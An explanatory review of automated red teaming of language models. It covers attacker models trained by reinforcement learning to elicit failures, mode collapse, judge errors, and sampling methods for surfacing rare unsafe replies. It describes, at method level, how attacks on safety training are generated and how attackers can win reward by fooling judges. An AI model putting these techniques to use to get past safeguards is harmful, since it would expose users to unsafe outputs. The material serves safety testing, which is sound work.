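# Sampling diverse model behaviours and preventing mode collapse in trained adversarial prompt generators

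## Models under test, attacker models and rewards

Red teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it fail, so that its developers learn of the failures before anyone else does. A failure can be an insult, a false political claim, a private phone number or instructions for a crime. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) released 38,961 attacks for others to study. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used one language model to write questions for another and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Developers now combine manual and automated red teaming. OpenAI, for example, uses them both separately and together, as *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes.

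Testers can't try every input or read every output, so they work with samples, which can easily be lopsided. To learn what a model does, they need a small set of outputs that shows the whole range. If they train a second model to write attacks, they need it to find many different ones, but it tends to find one that works and repeat it with small changes. A mode is a group of similar prompts that all score well, and mode collapse is the concentration of the output on one or a few modes when others exist.

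### One round of training

The target model is the language model under test. The attacker model generates prompts meant to make the target fail. The judge, usually a classifier or another language model, classifies the target's answer as a failure or not. The judge can also be a short program, such as one mentioned by Perez and colleagues that checks an answer for a social security number.

These parts are enough to run a test without any training. Perez and colleagues sampled half a million questions from an ordinary language model and put them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier marked 3.7% of the replies, 18,444 in all, as offensive. To raise that share, they trained the question generator with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and is updated to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If a question draws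 an insult from the chatbot, for instance, the update makes that question more likely. The reward usually comes from the judge.

An attacker model assigns a probability to every prompt it could write. This distribution is called the policy, and each attack is a random draw from it. Suppose a policy produces prompt A 70% of the time and prompt B 30% of the time, and A makes the target fail half the time and B a tenth of the time. With a reward of 1 for each failure and 0 otherwise, the expected reward, meaning the average per draw, is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. In general, it is the sum of π(x) r(x) over all prompts x, where π(x) is the probability of a prompt and r(x) is its average reward. Training adjusts π to increase this sum. Moving all the probability to A would raise it to 0.5, but the attacker would then stop producing B, which also exposes a real weakness in the target.

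*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, as the attacker and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as the target. In a round, the attacker receives descriptions of 96 behaviours to elicit, with no hints about strategy, and writes 16 attacks for each, or 1,536 in total. The behaviours come from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The target answers each attack, and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark marks the answer 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. This mark is the attacker's only reward.

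The update then scores each attack relative to the others for the same behaviour, by subtracting the group's average reward from the attack's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attacks succeeded, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes the wording of the successes more likely and that of the failures less likely. If all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed, every score is zero and the group doesn't affect the update. The software picks at most 512 of the attacks with nonzero scores at random and trains the attacker on them once. The updated attacker then writes the next 1,536 attacks. This procedure is called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), and several of the 2026 studies use it.

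Many versions of the loop also penalize the attacker for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution p is from the starting model's distribution q, as the sum of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)). If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the trained one writes them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. It is 0.69 if the trained model writes only A, and zero if nothing has changed. Perez and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward prompt. Tava used one too, with a small weight of 0.005.

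Other teams have varied the reward. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, wanted an attacker that would work on goals that have no classifier yet, such as eliciting malware. They had a large language model write a scoring rubric for each goal and a judge model apply it. The reward is low if the output contains no usable attack, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that fails, and high for one that succeeds.

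Safety tuning can use the failures found in the loop to train the target further, so that it refuses or answers harmlessly where it used to fail. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) turns each successful attack into a pair of answers to the same prompt and trains the target to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer. It also includes a smaller set of harmless requests, for which the target learns to prefer an answer to a refusal, because training only on the attack pairs might teach it to refuse everything. Co-training alternates between training the attacker and training the target in this way.

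### What a success rate counts

Researchers usually summarise a test by its attack success rate, a term that covers two different quantities. One is the share of attacks that succeed, so 154 successes in 1,536 attacks give a rate of 10%. The other is the share of goals that the attacker achieves, which depends heavily on the number of tries per goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The higher score came from picking the most promising of 392 sampled answers per goal, while the lower score used a single answer. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries.

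Counting by goals may look like a way to reward breadth. It isn't, because the same trick can carry every goal on the list.

The judge's mistakes also affect both ways of counting. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if a judge catches a share t of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, a target with a true failure rate of α will have a measured rate of tα + f(1 − α) on average. With t at 90%, f at 10% and α at 5%, the measured rate averages 14%.

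In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers. All eight agreed on 928, almost always that the attack had failed. The remaining 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator, one of the researchers, counted as successful attacks, so the judges disagreed about most of the attacks that worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges often performed close to chance on 6,642 human-labelled answers. The result is this poor partly because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to get right. Still, the flagged answers matter most for a trained attacker, which gets the same reward for fooling the judge as for causing a real failure.

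### Why repeated attacks are a problem

An attacker model that writes a thousand variations on one weakness may succeed 95% of the time, but testers learn only about that weakness. Perez and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments. With the weakest KL penalty they tried, the trained attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the rate of the untrained one. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

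Researchers commonly measure this kind of repetition by comparing the prompts' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Two questions about tax law would have similar embeddings, and a soup recipe would have a quite different one. Cosine distance treats two lists as arrows and equals one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For example, the distance between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.2, and the distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, is 1.

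Tava used this measure to follow three co-training runs. The share of test behaviours for which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose steadily from at most 4% at the start to between 58% and 85% at the final check, while the average cosine distance between attacks on the same behaviour fell by 37–39%. The success rate alone would not have revealed this fall. Part of it comes from length, because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to have smaller distances between them. Among attacks of similar length, the distance still fell by 28–32%.

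Safety tuning may suffer as well, because a target that trains on near-copies of one attack is exposed to a narrow range of failures and can remain vulnerable to other attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) co-trained a target against an attacker whose output had narrowed in this way. The tuned target's failure rate dropped from 18.8% to 4.7% on the HarmBench requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a set of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training) unlike those its attacker had been writing. The researchers suggest that the narrow attacks may explain the gap. This is plausible but untested, because they did not train a second target on more varied attacks.

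The choice of judge can worsen mode collapse. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker trained on a general safety classifier may elicit only profanity, even though the classifier recognises many other harms. Profanity is enough to earn the reward, so the attacker has no incentive to elicit anything else.

Variety alone is not very useful. Random strings of letters differ greatly from one another but make poor attacks. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated red-teaming attackers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work. It is hard to generate attacks that are both varied and successful, and published tests mostly measure success. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in a search that ended in June 2025. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate and 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks.

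### When nobody knows what the failures are

All of this requires a judge, and often there isn't one. A team about to release a model may have only a vague idea of what could go wrong, so it first has to look at what the model does. The team can generate tens of thousands of outputs, but people can read and label only some of them. A random sample mostly shows common behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in one output in a thousand, a random sample of a hundred has a 90% chance of missing it. Diversity sampling selects outputs that differ from one another, and aims to reveal a wider range of behaviours for the same amount of reading.

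In this task, testers choose among outputs without a score, because they are reading to find out what deserves a bad score. Training an attacker model to generate prompts, by contrast, can start only after someone has defined a numerical measure of failure.

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) combined the two tasks into one procedure in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. They objected that earlier automated red teaming started with a classifier for the target harm, and that anyone with such a classifier could use it to filter the model's training data or outputs instead. The objection has merit, but a search can still be useful to someone who has a classifier. Perez and colleagues used a classifier to find failures that helped identify particular examples worth removing from the chatbot's training data and changes to make to its instructions.

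"Explore, Establish, Exploit" by Casper and colleagues describes a three-step procedure. To explore, the testers sample the target's outputs and pick a diverse subset. To establish, people label that subset and the testers train a classifier on the labels. To exploit, the testers train an attacker model, using the classifier to score the outputs its prompts produce. The order matters because reading the outputs can change what the testers decide to measure. When the team set out to make GPT-3 state falsehoods, they found so many sentences that were neither clearly true nor clearly false that they added a third label for them. However, both experiments began with a known type of failure (toxic text in one, false claims in the other), so they did not test the procedure on a team with no idea what to look for.

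The exploit step also needed an extra reward for prompts that differ from the others in their batch, to prevent repetition. When Casper and colleagues removed this reward from the GPT-3 experiment, the attacker wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

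## Clustering a model's outputs to sample them evenly

For the explore step, Casper and colleagues take a large pool of the target's outputs, group similar ones into clusters, and sample the same number from each cluster. This makes an output from a small cluster more likely to be read than it would be in a random draw.

Their first target was GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which generated the pool of 80,000 sentences. The team sampled whole paragraphs and split them into sentences, because sentences generated separately would mostly have been opening lines. The embeddings came from the target itself. A language model breaks text into short units called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, and the numbers a layer computes for a token are its activations. In GPT-2 these depend only on the text up to that token, so only the last token's activations reflect the whole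 sentence. Casper and colleagues used the last token's activations in the last layer. They chose activations because other research had suggested that these may contain something like the model's intentions. The k-means algorithm then sorted the 80,000 embeddings into 100 clusters, and the team drew 200 sentences at random from each, for a total of 20,000.

### How k-means forms clusters

The tester chooses the number of clusters, k. Each cluster has a centroid, which is the average of the embeddings in it. K-means tries to make the clusters tight by minimising

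J = Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − cⱼ‖²

where the outer sum runs over the k clusters, the inner sum runs over the embeddings x in cluster j, and ‖x − cⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance from x to the cluster's centroid cⱼ.

Checking every possible grouping would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates between two steps, as *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023) describes. It assigns every point to the nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the average of its assigned points. Neither step can increase J, and the algorithm stops when nothing changes.

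For example, suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 2, 10 and 12, and two centroids start at 0 and 2. The first assignment puts the point at 0 in one cluster and the other three in the second, which gives J = 164. Moving the centroids to the cluster averages, 0 and 8, lowers J to 56. The point at 2 is now closer to the centroid at 0, so it joins that cluster and J falls to 24. The centroids then move to 1 and 11, J falls to 4, and the algorithm stops with 0 and 2 in one cluster and 10 and 12 in the other.

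With more points, a poor start can leave the algorithm stuck with a poor grouping. A common variant, k-means++, picks the starting centroids one at a time and spreads them out.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has 10,000 outputs and time to read 100. Of the 10,000, 100 show a rare behaviour, such as giving out a private phone number. A random sample of 100 contains one example on average and has about a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

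Suppose the team makes 20 clusters and reads five outputs from each. If the 100 examples form their own cluster, the team will see five of them. If they are in a cluster of 500, a fifth of that cluster shows the behaviour, so the five outputs read from it contain one example on average, the same as 100 outputs drawn at random from the whole set. In a cluster of 2,000, the average falls to a quarter of an example and the chance of seeing any to about 23%, so the team would have done better without clustering.

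The break-even size is 500 because that is the average cluster size (10,000 outputs divided by 20 clusters). Drawing equally from every cluster raises the chance of picking each output in a smaller cluster and lowers it for each output in a larger one.

The possible gain from clustering also depends on how much of the pool the team reads. Casper and colleagues kept a quarter of their sentences. A random sample of that size would already contain about a quarter of the examples of any behaviour, so clustering could at best have quadrupled that number. If a team reads only one output in a hundred, clustering could increase the number up to a hundredfold.

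### Recovering the true rate

Equal draws distort how common a behaviour looks. When the rare outputs have their own cluster, they make up 5% of what the team reads and 1% of the pool. To correct for this, the team can count each output according to how many outputs it stands for. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, set out the standard formula, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

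estimated rate = (1/N) Σ zᵢ/sᵢ

Here N is the size of the pool, the sum runs over the outputs the team read, zᵢ is 1 if output i shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ is the probability that the draw includes output i. In the pure cluster this probability is 5 in 100, so each of the five examples counts as 20. Together they count as 100 out of 10,000, which is the true rate of 1%.

The formula also works when the examples are mixed into a larger cluster, but only on average. In the cluster of 500, each example the team sees counts as 100, so the estimate is 0% if it sees none, 1% if it sees one and 2% if it sees two. In the cluster of 2,000, seeing one example gives an estimate of 4%, and most draws give an estimate of zero.

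A team that mainly wants an accurate rate should draw from each cluster in proportion to its size, as Fogliato and colleagues recommend. They show that, for large clusters, the expected squared error is never greater than with a random draw of the same size. In the example with a pure cluster, the team would always read exactly one of the rare outputs, whereas a random draw has a 63% chance of including any. But the team would give up the other four examples, which it would want when trying to understand a new failure.

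They tested this on image classifiers, where the squared error fell about tenfold on some tasks and not at all on others. They also tried Neyman allocation, which draws more samples from clusters whose members vary more. This can reduce the error further, but it relies on an estimate of how much each cluster varies, and with poor estimates it sometimes did worse than random sampling.

The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise that a team used to choose training examples for a model that reads documents. The team gave large clusters quotas in proportion to their size and multiplied the quotas of small clusters by a fixed factor. They wanted to keep rare page layouts in the sample without letting them dominate it.

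### Why rare behaviours may get no cluster

The benefit in the worked example comes entirely from the rare outputs having a small cluster to themselves. K-means often doesn't give them one. It minimizes a sum of distances over all outputs, so splitting a group of thousands can reduce the total more than keeping a handful of unusual outputs separate.

In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with 5,000 points spaced evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, two points at 2 and two at 3. A person asked for three clusters would centre them on 1, 2 and 3, which gives J = 16.7. K-means can lower J to about 5.2 (the paper gives 6.0) by splitting the common group into two equal clusters, centred on 0.95 and 1.05, and merging the two rare groups into one, centred on 2.5. The researchers saw the same tendency in a large collection of web images,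 where 300 of 10,000 clusters represented websites.

Vo and colleagues cite a more discouraging mathematical result. When the number of clusters is large, the density of centroids in a region is proportional to p^(d/(d+2)), where p is the density of the data there and d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. If one region has 1,000 times the data density of another, it has 10 times the centroid density when d = 1 and about 986 times when d = 1,000. At high d, the clusters therefore follow the data so closely that drawing equally from each differs little from drawing at random.

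This probably overstates the problem for a run with 100 clusters, because the result describes a limit and real embeddings tend to vary along fewer dimensions than they have. It is still a reason to test whether clustering helps, but Casper and colleagues do not compare the clustered draw with a random one in their main experiments or appendices. The comparison would have been easy for GPT-2-xl, because an existing toxicity classifier supplied the labels and could have labelled all 80,000 sentences. They report that it marked fewer than 1% of the 20,000 chosen sentences as toxic, but give no figure for all 80,000.

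Vo and colleagues propose running k-means repeatedly, with each level after the first clustering the centroids from the previous one. Centroids are somewhat more evenly spread than the data they come from, so each level produces a more even set. At each level they also redraw a few points per cluster and recompute the centroids from those. With 9,000 simulated points on a square, three levels spread the clusters almost uniformly, while ordinary k-means crowded them into the dense areas. They designed the method to select training data, and language models trained on the selected text did better on four benchmarks than models trained on the raw text. Those results don't show whether the method would help a tester find more kinds of failure.

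It is simpler to ask for many more clusters than there are likely kinds of output. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) recommends this as a first step because small clusters are more likely to contain only one kind. But a team that reads 100 outputs can cover at most 100 clusters. *FLEx* (2026), a method that collects written explanations of a model's errors, selects the error closest to each cluster's centroid. That error is likely to be typical of its cluster, but unusual members have no chance of selection. The Horvitz–Thompson formula therefore doesn't apply, because it requires every output to have some chance of selection.

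### Clusters that follow topic

K-means can only group outputs by what the embedding captures, and text embeddings tend to capture subject matter. A polite answer and an insulting answer about tax may end up in the same cluster, while other insults are scattered among answers about cooking and football. Insults scattered this way don't form a small cluster of their own, so drawing equally from each cluster does little to increase their share of the sample.

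The target model's own activations might separate behaviours better than a general-purpose embedding, but Casper and colleagues did not compare the two. For GPT-3, they switched to a separate text encoder because OpenAI's API did not provide activations.

*One note in three* (2026), a census of three AI systems that write clinical notes, produced clusters that it describes as groups of similar clinical situations. The researchers embedded 618 verified findings and clustered them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and does not need the number of clusters in advance. It found 17 clusters and left 55 findings unassigned as noise. The researchers planned to assign each cluster to a category in a broader classification scheme if 60% of its members agreed on that category. The highest agreement in any cluster was 53% and the median was 30%, so a language model assigned the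 categories instead.

HDBSCAN has the advantage of not forcing odd outputs into clusters where they don't belong. But this census required at least 10 members per cluster, so a new failure with only nine cases could not have formed its own. Anyone using such clusters to look for rare failures should therefore also read the noise, meaning the findings left unclustered, which made up 9% of the total here. Cluster names can also mislead. In the census, a language model based each name on the 20 findings nearest the cluster's centre, so a rare behaviour at the edge of a large cluster would probably not have affected the name.

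Some recent methods build information about failure into the embedding. *ProbeLLM* (2026) includes data such as the model's answer and a checker's verdict, so that the clusters reflect how the model fails as well as what the question is about. *FailureScope* (2026) compares many models and groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. It found 25 clusters and left 3% of the tasks as noise. It concluded that failure patterns were more informative for this purpose than the text of the tasks.

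The clusters in *FailureScope* are only weakly separated. Their silhouette score, which compares how close items are to their own cluster with how close they are to the nearest other one, was 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers also shuffled each model's results 1,000 times and found much more structure in the real data than in the shuffled data, which suggests that the clusters are real. One cluster of 278 tasks separated so poorly that the researchers clustered it again.

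These methods suit a team that already knows which answers are failures. In image experiments, Fogliato and colleagues similarly found that clusters based on predicted errors generally gave more accurate estimates than clusters based on embeddings. During the explore step, testers may have neither a checker nor predictions of errors, so they have to use an embedding that may group outputs by topic.

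### Choosing the number of clusters

No rule reliably gives the right number of clusters. *FLEx* uses the elbow method, which adds clusters until another one barely reduces the spread within clusters. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) groups harmful chatbot replies with k-means, choosing k by comparing silhouette scores across a range of values, then repeats the procedure inside each cluster to find subgroups. Both rules use distances between embeddings, so they can favour a neat division by topic over a messier one by behaviour.

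A fixed number of clusters can also become wrong as a model changes. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses k-means with two clusters during training to separate honest solutions from ones that exploit a flaw in the reward. At step 10 the data formed roughly two groups, but by step 25 a third had appeared, and the method's accuracy score fell because it still sorted everything into two.

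Clustering methods that don't take a preset number of clusters need some other setting, such as a distance threshold. In the *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), researchers grouped short titles of failures by merging clusters until the average cosine distance between them exceeded 0.35. Most clusters had one to three members, and a few large ones covered common problems such as a missing final answer. They warn that the result depends on the threshold and the embedding model. A team can at least repeat the clustering with other thresholds and embedding models to check whether the same groups appear.

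### From labels to a classifier

Casper and colleagues labelled the GPT-2-xl sentences with the existing toxicity classifier instead of human labellers, so that they could measure the results precisely. The classifier found fewer than 200 toxic sentences among the 20,000, even though the team counted anything with an estimated toxicity of 10% or more as toxic. To balance the data, they added automatic paraphrases before training five new classifiers. On average, these recognised 76% of toxic sentences and more than 99% of harmless ones in a validation set. Paraphrasing can't add a kind of toxicity that is missing from the sample, which is one reason the earlier choice of sentences matters.

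In the GPT-3 experiment, people labelled the sentences. Without a prompt, the model rarely wrote anything that a reader could call objectively true or false, so the team gave it eight openings, such as "A weird fact:", and trained a filter to discard the 15% of sentences that least resembled factual claims. They also removed sentences with pronouns and sentences that did not end in a full stop. From the remaining pool, they again took 80,000 sentences and used k-means to choose 20,000. Clustering can't recover what such filters remove, or find behaviours that the eight openings never elicit.

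Two contractors labelled each sentence true, false or "neither", according to what a typical person would know. The team had added "neither" for opinions, vague claims and little-known facts. "Rainforests are amazing places", for example, was labelled "neither". If only one contractor chose "neither", the sentence took the other's label. If one chose true and the other false, it was labelled "neither". In the end, 60% of the sentences were labelled true, 22% false and 18% "neither".

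The team published the result as a dataset called CommonClaim. Its labels record common belief, which can differ from the truth. For example, a sentence about camels storing water in their humps counts as true because many people believe it. A classifier trained on these labels may therefore miss popular misconceptions, which are among the falsehoods a developer might most want to find.

### CommonClaim and CREAK

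Collecting 40,000 human labels is expensive, so Casper and colleagues also tried CREAK, an existing dataset of 11,547 claims labelled true or false, none of which came from GPT-3. In the usual test, on validation data from their own datasets, the classifiers trained on CREAK correctly identified 75% of false claims, while those trained on CommonClaim identified only 44%. The CommonClaim classifiers also recognised just 19% of the "neither" sentences, which is worse than guessing at random among the three labels.

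The ranking changed when the team applied the classifiers to GPT-3's own sentences. People had marked 22% of these as false. The CommonClaim classifiers marked 30%, and the CREAK classifiers marked 61%.

The team then used each set of classifiers to reward an attacker model. With CREAK, the share of GPT-3's outputs classified as false rose to 95%, but the outputs showed no apparent tendency to be false. Many were violent or abusive text that made no factual claim, so neither of the classifier's two labels fit them. With CommonClaim, the share rose to 74%. Many of these outputs were garbled, but some contained political misinformation. The evidence for this difference is limited because the researchers based it on their own reading of outputs from two training runs per dataset, and did not have people measure how many of the outputs were false.

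Casper and colleagues credit the better result to data from the target model and to the third label, but this explanation seems incomplete given another of their experiments. They asked ChatGPT-3.5-turbo to label the same 20,000 sentences with the same three options and trained classifiers on its answers. An attacker rewarded by these classifiers also produced outputs with no apparent tendency to be false, even though the data came from the target model and included the third label.

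The difference was the labeller. ChatGPT agreed with the human labels on only 54% of the sentences. It labelled 38% of them "neither", compared with 18% for people, and it gave that label to half of the sentences that people considered false. A newer model might agree with people more often, but a team would have to label part of the sample by hand to find out.

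## Other ways to pick or produce diverse outputs

K-means can miss a rare behaviour by merging it into a larger cluster. Farthest-first selection, determinantal point processes and density-corrected draws select outputs without clustering, using the distances between outputs or the density around them. These methods still rely on embeddings, so if an embedding captures topic better than behaviour, the sample will vary mostly in topic.

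### Farthest-first selection

Farthest-first selection starts with any output, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest chosen output. Suppose the embeddings lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 30. If the first pick is 0, the next picks are 30, 10 and 3, in that order. The output at 10 comes before the one at 3 because the nearest chosen output to both is at 0, and 10 is farther from it.

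Under this rule, being common doesn't make an output more likely to be picked. Once the sample contains one refusal, a thousand nearly identical refusals are all close to it and are picked last. Biologists have a similar problem with large collections of cells, where random draws are poor at preserving rare cell types. Song, Xi and colleagues built *scSampler*, a fast version of the rule, for this reason.

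The order of the picks is also useful. *Intelligent sampling for surrogate modeling, hyperparameter optimization, and data analysis* (2023) describes how early picks cover the whole space coarsely and later ones fill in the gaps. A team that runs out of time halfway through its reading list will therefore still have seen examples from across the pool.

Finding the most diverse set of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Farthest-first selection is a fast approximation. *MolPILE* (2025) uses it, under the name MaxMin, to pick varied starting points in a collection of 222 million molecules. Choosing 100 outputs from 10,000 takes about a million distance calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

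The main drawback is that the rule picks garbled text and replies in the wrong language early, because they tend to lie far from everything else. In the example, the output at 30 would have been the second pick whatever it contained. *Diversity sampling is an implicit regularization for kernel methods* (2020) found that when a data set contained outliers, a greedy and very diverse selection could represent the data poorly, while randomised methods did not have this problem. A team can filter out garbled text first, but the filter may also remove the strange outputs the team is looking for.

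### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets of items that favours sets whose members differ. It uses a matrix of pairwise similarities, with one row and one column for each output and 1s on the diagonal. The probability of drawing a set is proportional to the determinant of the submatrix formed by the rows and columns for that set's outputs.

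For two outputs with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². A pair with similarity 0.9 has a determinant of 0.19 and a pair with similarity 0.1 has a determinant of 0.99, so the second pair is about five times as likely to be drawn. The effect grows with the size of the set. For three outputs, the determinant is 0.028 if every pair has similarity 0.9 and 0.972 if every pair has similarity 0.1, a ratio of about 35.

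If each output is an arrow of length 1, the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. Arrows that point in nearly the same direction span an almost flat box. A basic DPP draws sets of varying size, but testers can use a version that fixes the size.

Outliers still have good odds in such a draw, but they may not appear. Once an output's similarity to the others is near zero, extra distance hardly changes the determinant, so being extremely far away adds little to its odds.

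*Large-data determinantal clustering* (2021) compared DPP draws with simple random draws from two simulated data sets, scoring each subset by its probability under the DPP. The DPP draws scored higher, as expected, because a DPP tends to pick subsets that score well on this measure. Their scores also varied less, which matters to a team that will draw only one sample, since only some of the random draws were diverse.

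Memory use and computing time rise quickly with the size of the pool. A matrix for 10,000 outputs has 100 million entries, and the standard exact method takes about eight times as long when the pool doubles. A team could first reduce a large pool by random sampling, but that could discard the rare outputs.

### Correcting for density

Shang, Apley and Mehrotra (2022), in *Diversity Subsampling*, estimate the density f of the data around each point, then draw points at random with probability proportional to 1/f. Suppose 1,000 refusals and 10 leaks of private data occupy regions of the same size. The density among the refusals is 100 times as high, so each leak gets 100 times the weight of a refusal, and the first pick is equally likely to come from either group. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) uses a simpler version that bases each point's weight on its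 average distance to its nearest neighbours.

In the example, a sample of 100 would soon use up the leaks. Shang and colleagues accept this because they want to take most of the points in sparse regions. They draw without replacement and periodically re-estimate the density of the remaining points. Drawing with replacement can return the same few points repeatedly, because density estimates tend to be too low for isolated points. In one of their illustrations, 100 such draws from 3,000 points returned only 11 different points, three of which accounted for 59 of the draws.

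They also argue that rules that push points apart work badly when the data contains duplicates. To show this, they made five copies of each of 2,000 points drawn from a normal distribution, then selected 2,000 of the resulting 10,000. scSampler's selection was bunched in the middle, much like a random draw, while theirs was spread far more evenly. This is probably because farthest-first selection takes one copy of every distinct point before it takes a second copy of any, and the distinct points were themselves bunched. One copy of each might be better for someone reading model outputs, because rereading identical refusals wastes time.

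The method is fast, taking a few minutes to choose tens of thousands of points from a million. However, the main simulations used data with two or ten dimensions, while text embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands. Density estimates become unreliable in so many dimensions, so a team would probably have to compress the embeddings first, which might erase the distinction it cares about.

Shang and colleagues' method can also sample some regions more heavily than others, by drawing each point with weight g/f, where g is larger in regions that deserve more attention. In their example, g combines a constant with a measure of a classifier's uncertainty. This could suit a second round of reading, once the team has labelled enough outputs to train a rough classifier.

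The Horvitz–Thompson formula still works, at least approximately, for DPPs and density-corrected draws, but not for farthest-first selection, which is deterministic after the first pick.

In the regression experiments of *Diversity sampling is an implicit regularization for kernel methods*, uniform random sampling often reduced errors on typical data, while diverse sampling improved results more on unusual data. Testers looking for rare failures would probably accept that trade-off. But the experiments on these selection rules used simulated points and ordinary data sets, so it is less certain how much the rules help with language model outputs.

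### Widening the pool

A selection rule can only pick from outputs that are already in the pool. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 outputs, a pool of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing it. A team can generate a larger pool, but changing how it generates outputs may be more effective.

The simplest change is to raise the sampling temperature. A language model samples each token from a probability distribution. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales them to add up to 1. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 99% and the alternative has 1%, a temperature of 2 raises the alternative's probability to about 9%.

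Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models through Efficient Diverse Response*, tested the effect of temperature on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 64 replies to each harmful request. The share of requests that drew at least one unsafe reply rose steadily with temperature on all four of their benchmarks. They warn that very high temperatures produce incoherent text. A failure found this way may also be much rarer at users' settings, so the team should sample the same prompt again at those settings before deciding how serious the failure is.

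Varying the prompts can reveal behaviours that would not appear at any temperature. In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) proposed reusable recipes that a language model follows to write varied test prompts for a new application. *AuditBench* (2026) tested ways of auditing models that have hidden behaviours. It gives an investigating agent several tools that use a helper model to write diverse prompts, run the target model on them and return each prompt with its answer. The agent can add a hint about what to look for. A specific hint probably makes the prompts more relevant but less varied, so it makes sense to start without one.

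### Many replies to one prompt

Safety training makes unsafe replies less likely but often leaves them possible. If a prompt draws an unsafe reply once in a thousand tries, the chance of seeing at least one is 1.6% with 16 replies and 64% with 1,024. But nearly all of the 1,024 replies will be refusals, which take time to generate and read.

Hajra and colleagues try to get most of the benefit without finishing all those replies. They observed that unsafe replies mostly lie apart from refusals in the target's embedding space, and that the opening of a reply gives a good idea of where it is heading. Their method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), therefore starts many replies and drops the redundant ones early. To end up with 16 replies, it works as follows:

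1. Generate 1,024 openings of 64 tokens each and keep 256.
2. Extend these by 64 tokens and keep 64.
3. Extend these by 128 tokens and keep 16.
4. Extend the last 16 by up to 256 tokens.

At each cut, the method looks for the subset with the highest value of

average quality + λ × average distance between pairs

A reply's quality is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the target gave to its tokens, so garbled text scores low. The distance between two replies is the angle between their embeddings, taken from the target's last layer. With λ set to 64, the score depends mostly on distance. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, but a greedy procedure that adds one reply at a time always reaches at least half of the best possible value.

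Maximising the average distance between points is a weaker requirement than farthest-first selection. Among the points 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, the four with the highest average distance are 0, 1, 9 and 10, which form two close pairs and leave out the middle. Farthest-first selection, starting from 0, would pick 10 and then 5.

Hajra and colleagues chose not to use a judge during selection, because a judge might discard kinds of failure that it doesn't recognise. Judging comes at the end, when they count the requests for which at least one of the finished replies is unsafe. They tested four open models on 100 requests from each of four benchmarks, with these average results:

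| Method | 16 replies | 64 replies |
|---|---|---|
| PDPS | 83% | 96% |
| Ordinary sampling | 45% | 70% |
| Diverse beam search | 43% | 61% |

Diverse beam search, an older method, generates several replies together and encourages them to differ in wording. For every model and benchmark, the 64 replies from PDPS achieved at least 97% of the success rate of finishing all 1,024.

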